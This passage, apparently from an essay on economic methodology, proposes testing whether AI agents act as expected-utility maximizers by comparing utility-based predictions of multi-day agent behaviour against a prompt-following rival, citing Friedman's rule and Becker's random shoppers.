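The most informative test would follow Friedman's rule and compare the expected-utility model with a rival. Researchers would estimate an agent's utility function from short questions, then use it to predict what the agent will do over several days of work, including when it meets an obstacle or a situation its instructions don't cover. The rival forecast would assume only that the agent follows its prompt and repeats habits from its training. If the utility function predicted better across many tasks and prompts, the claim that AI agents act as if they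 maximize expected utility would have the kind of support that economists have for the law of demand. The test would also favor that claim over a rival, whereas the law of demand could not distinguish utility maximizers from Becker's random shoppers.
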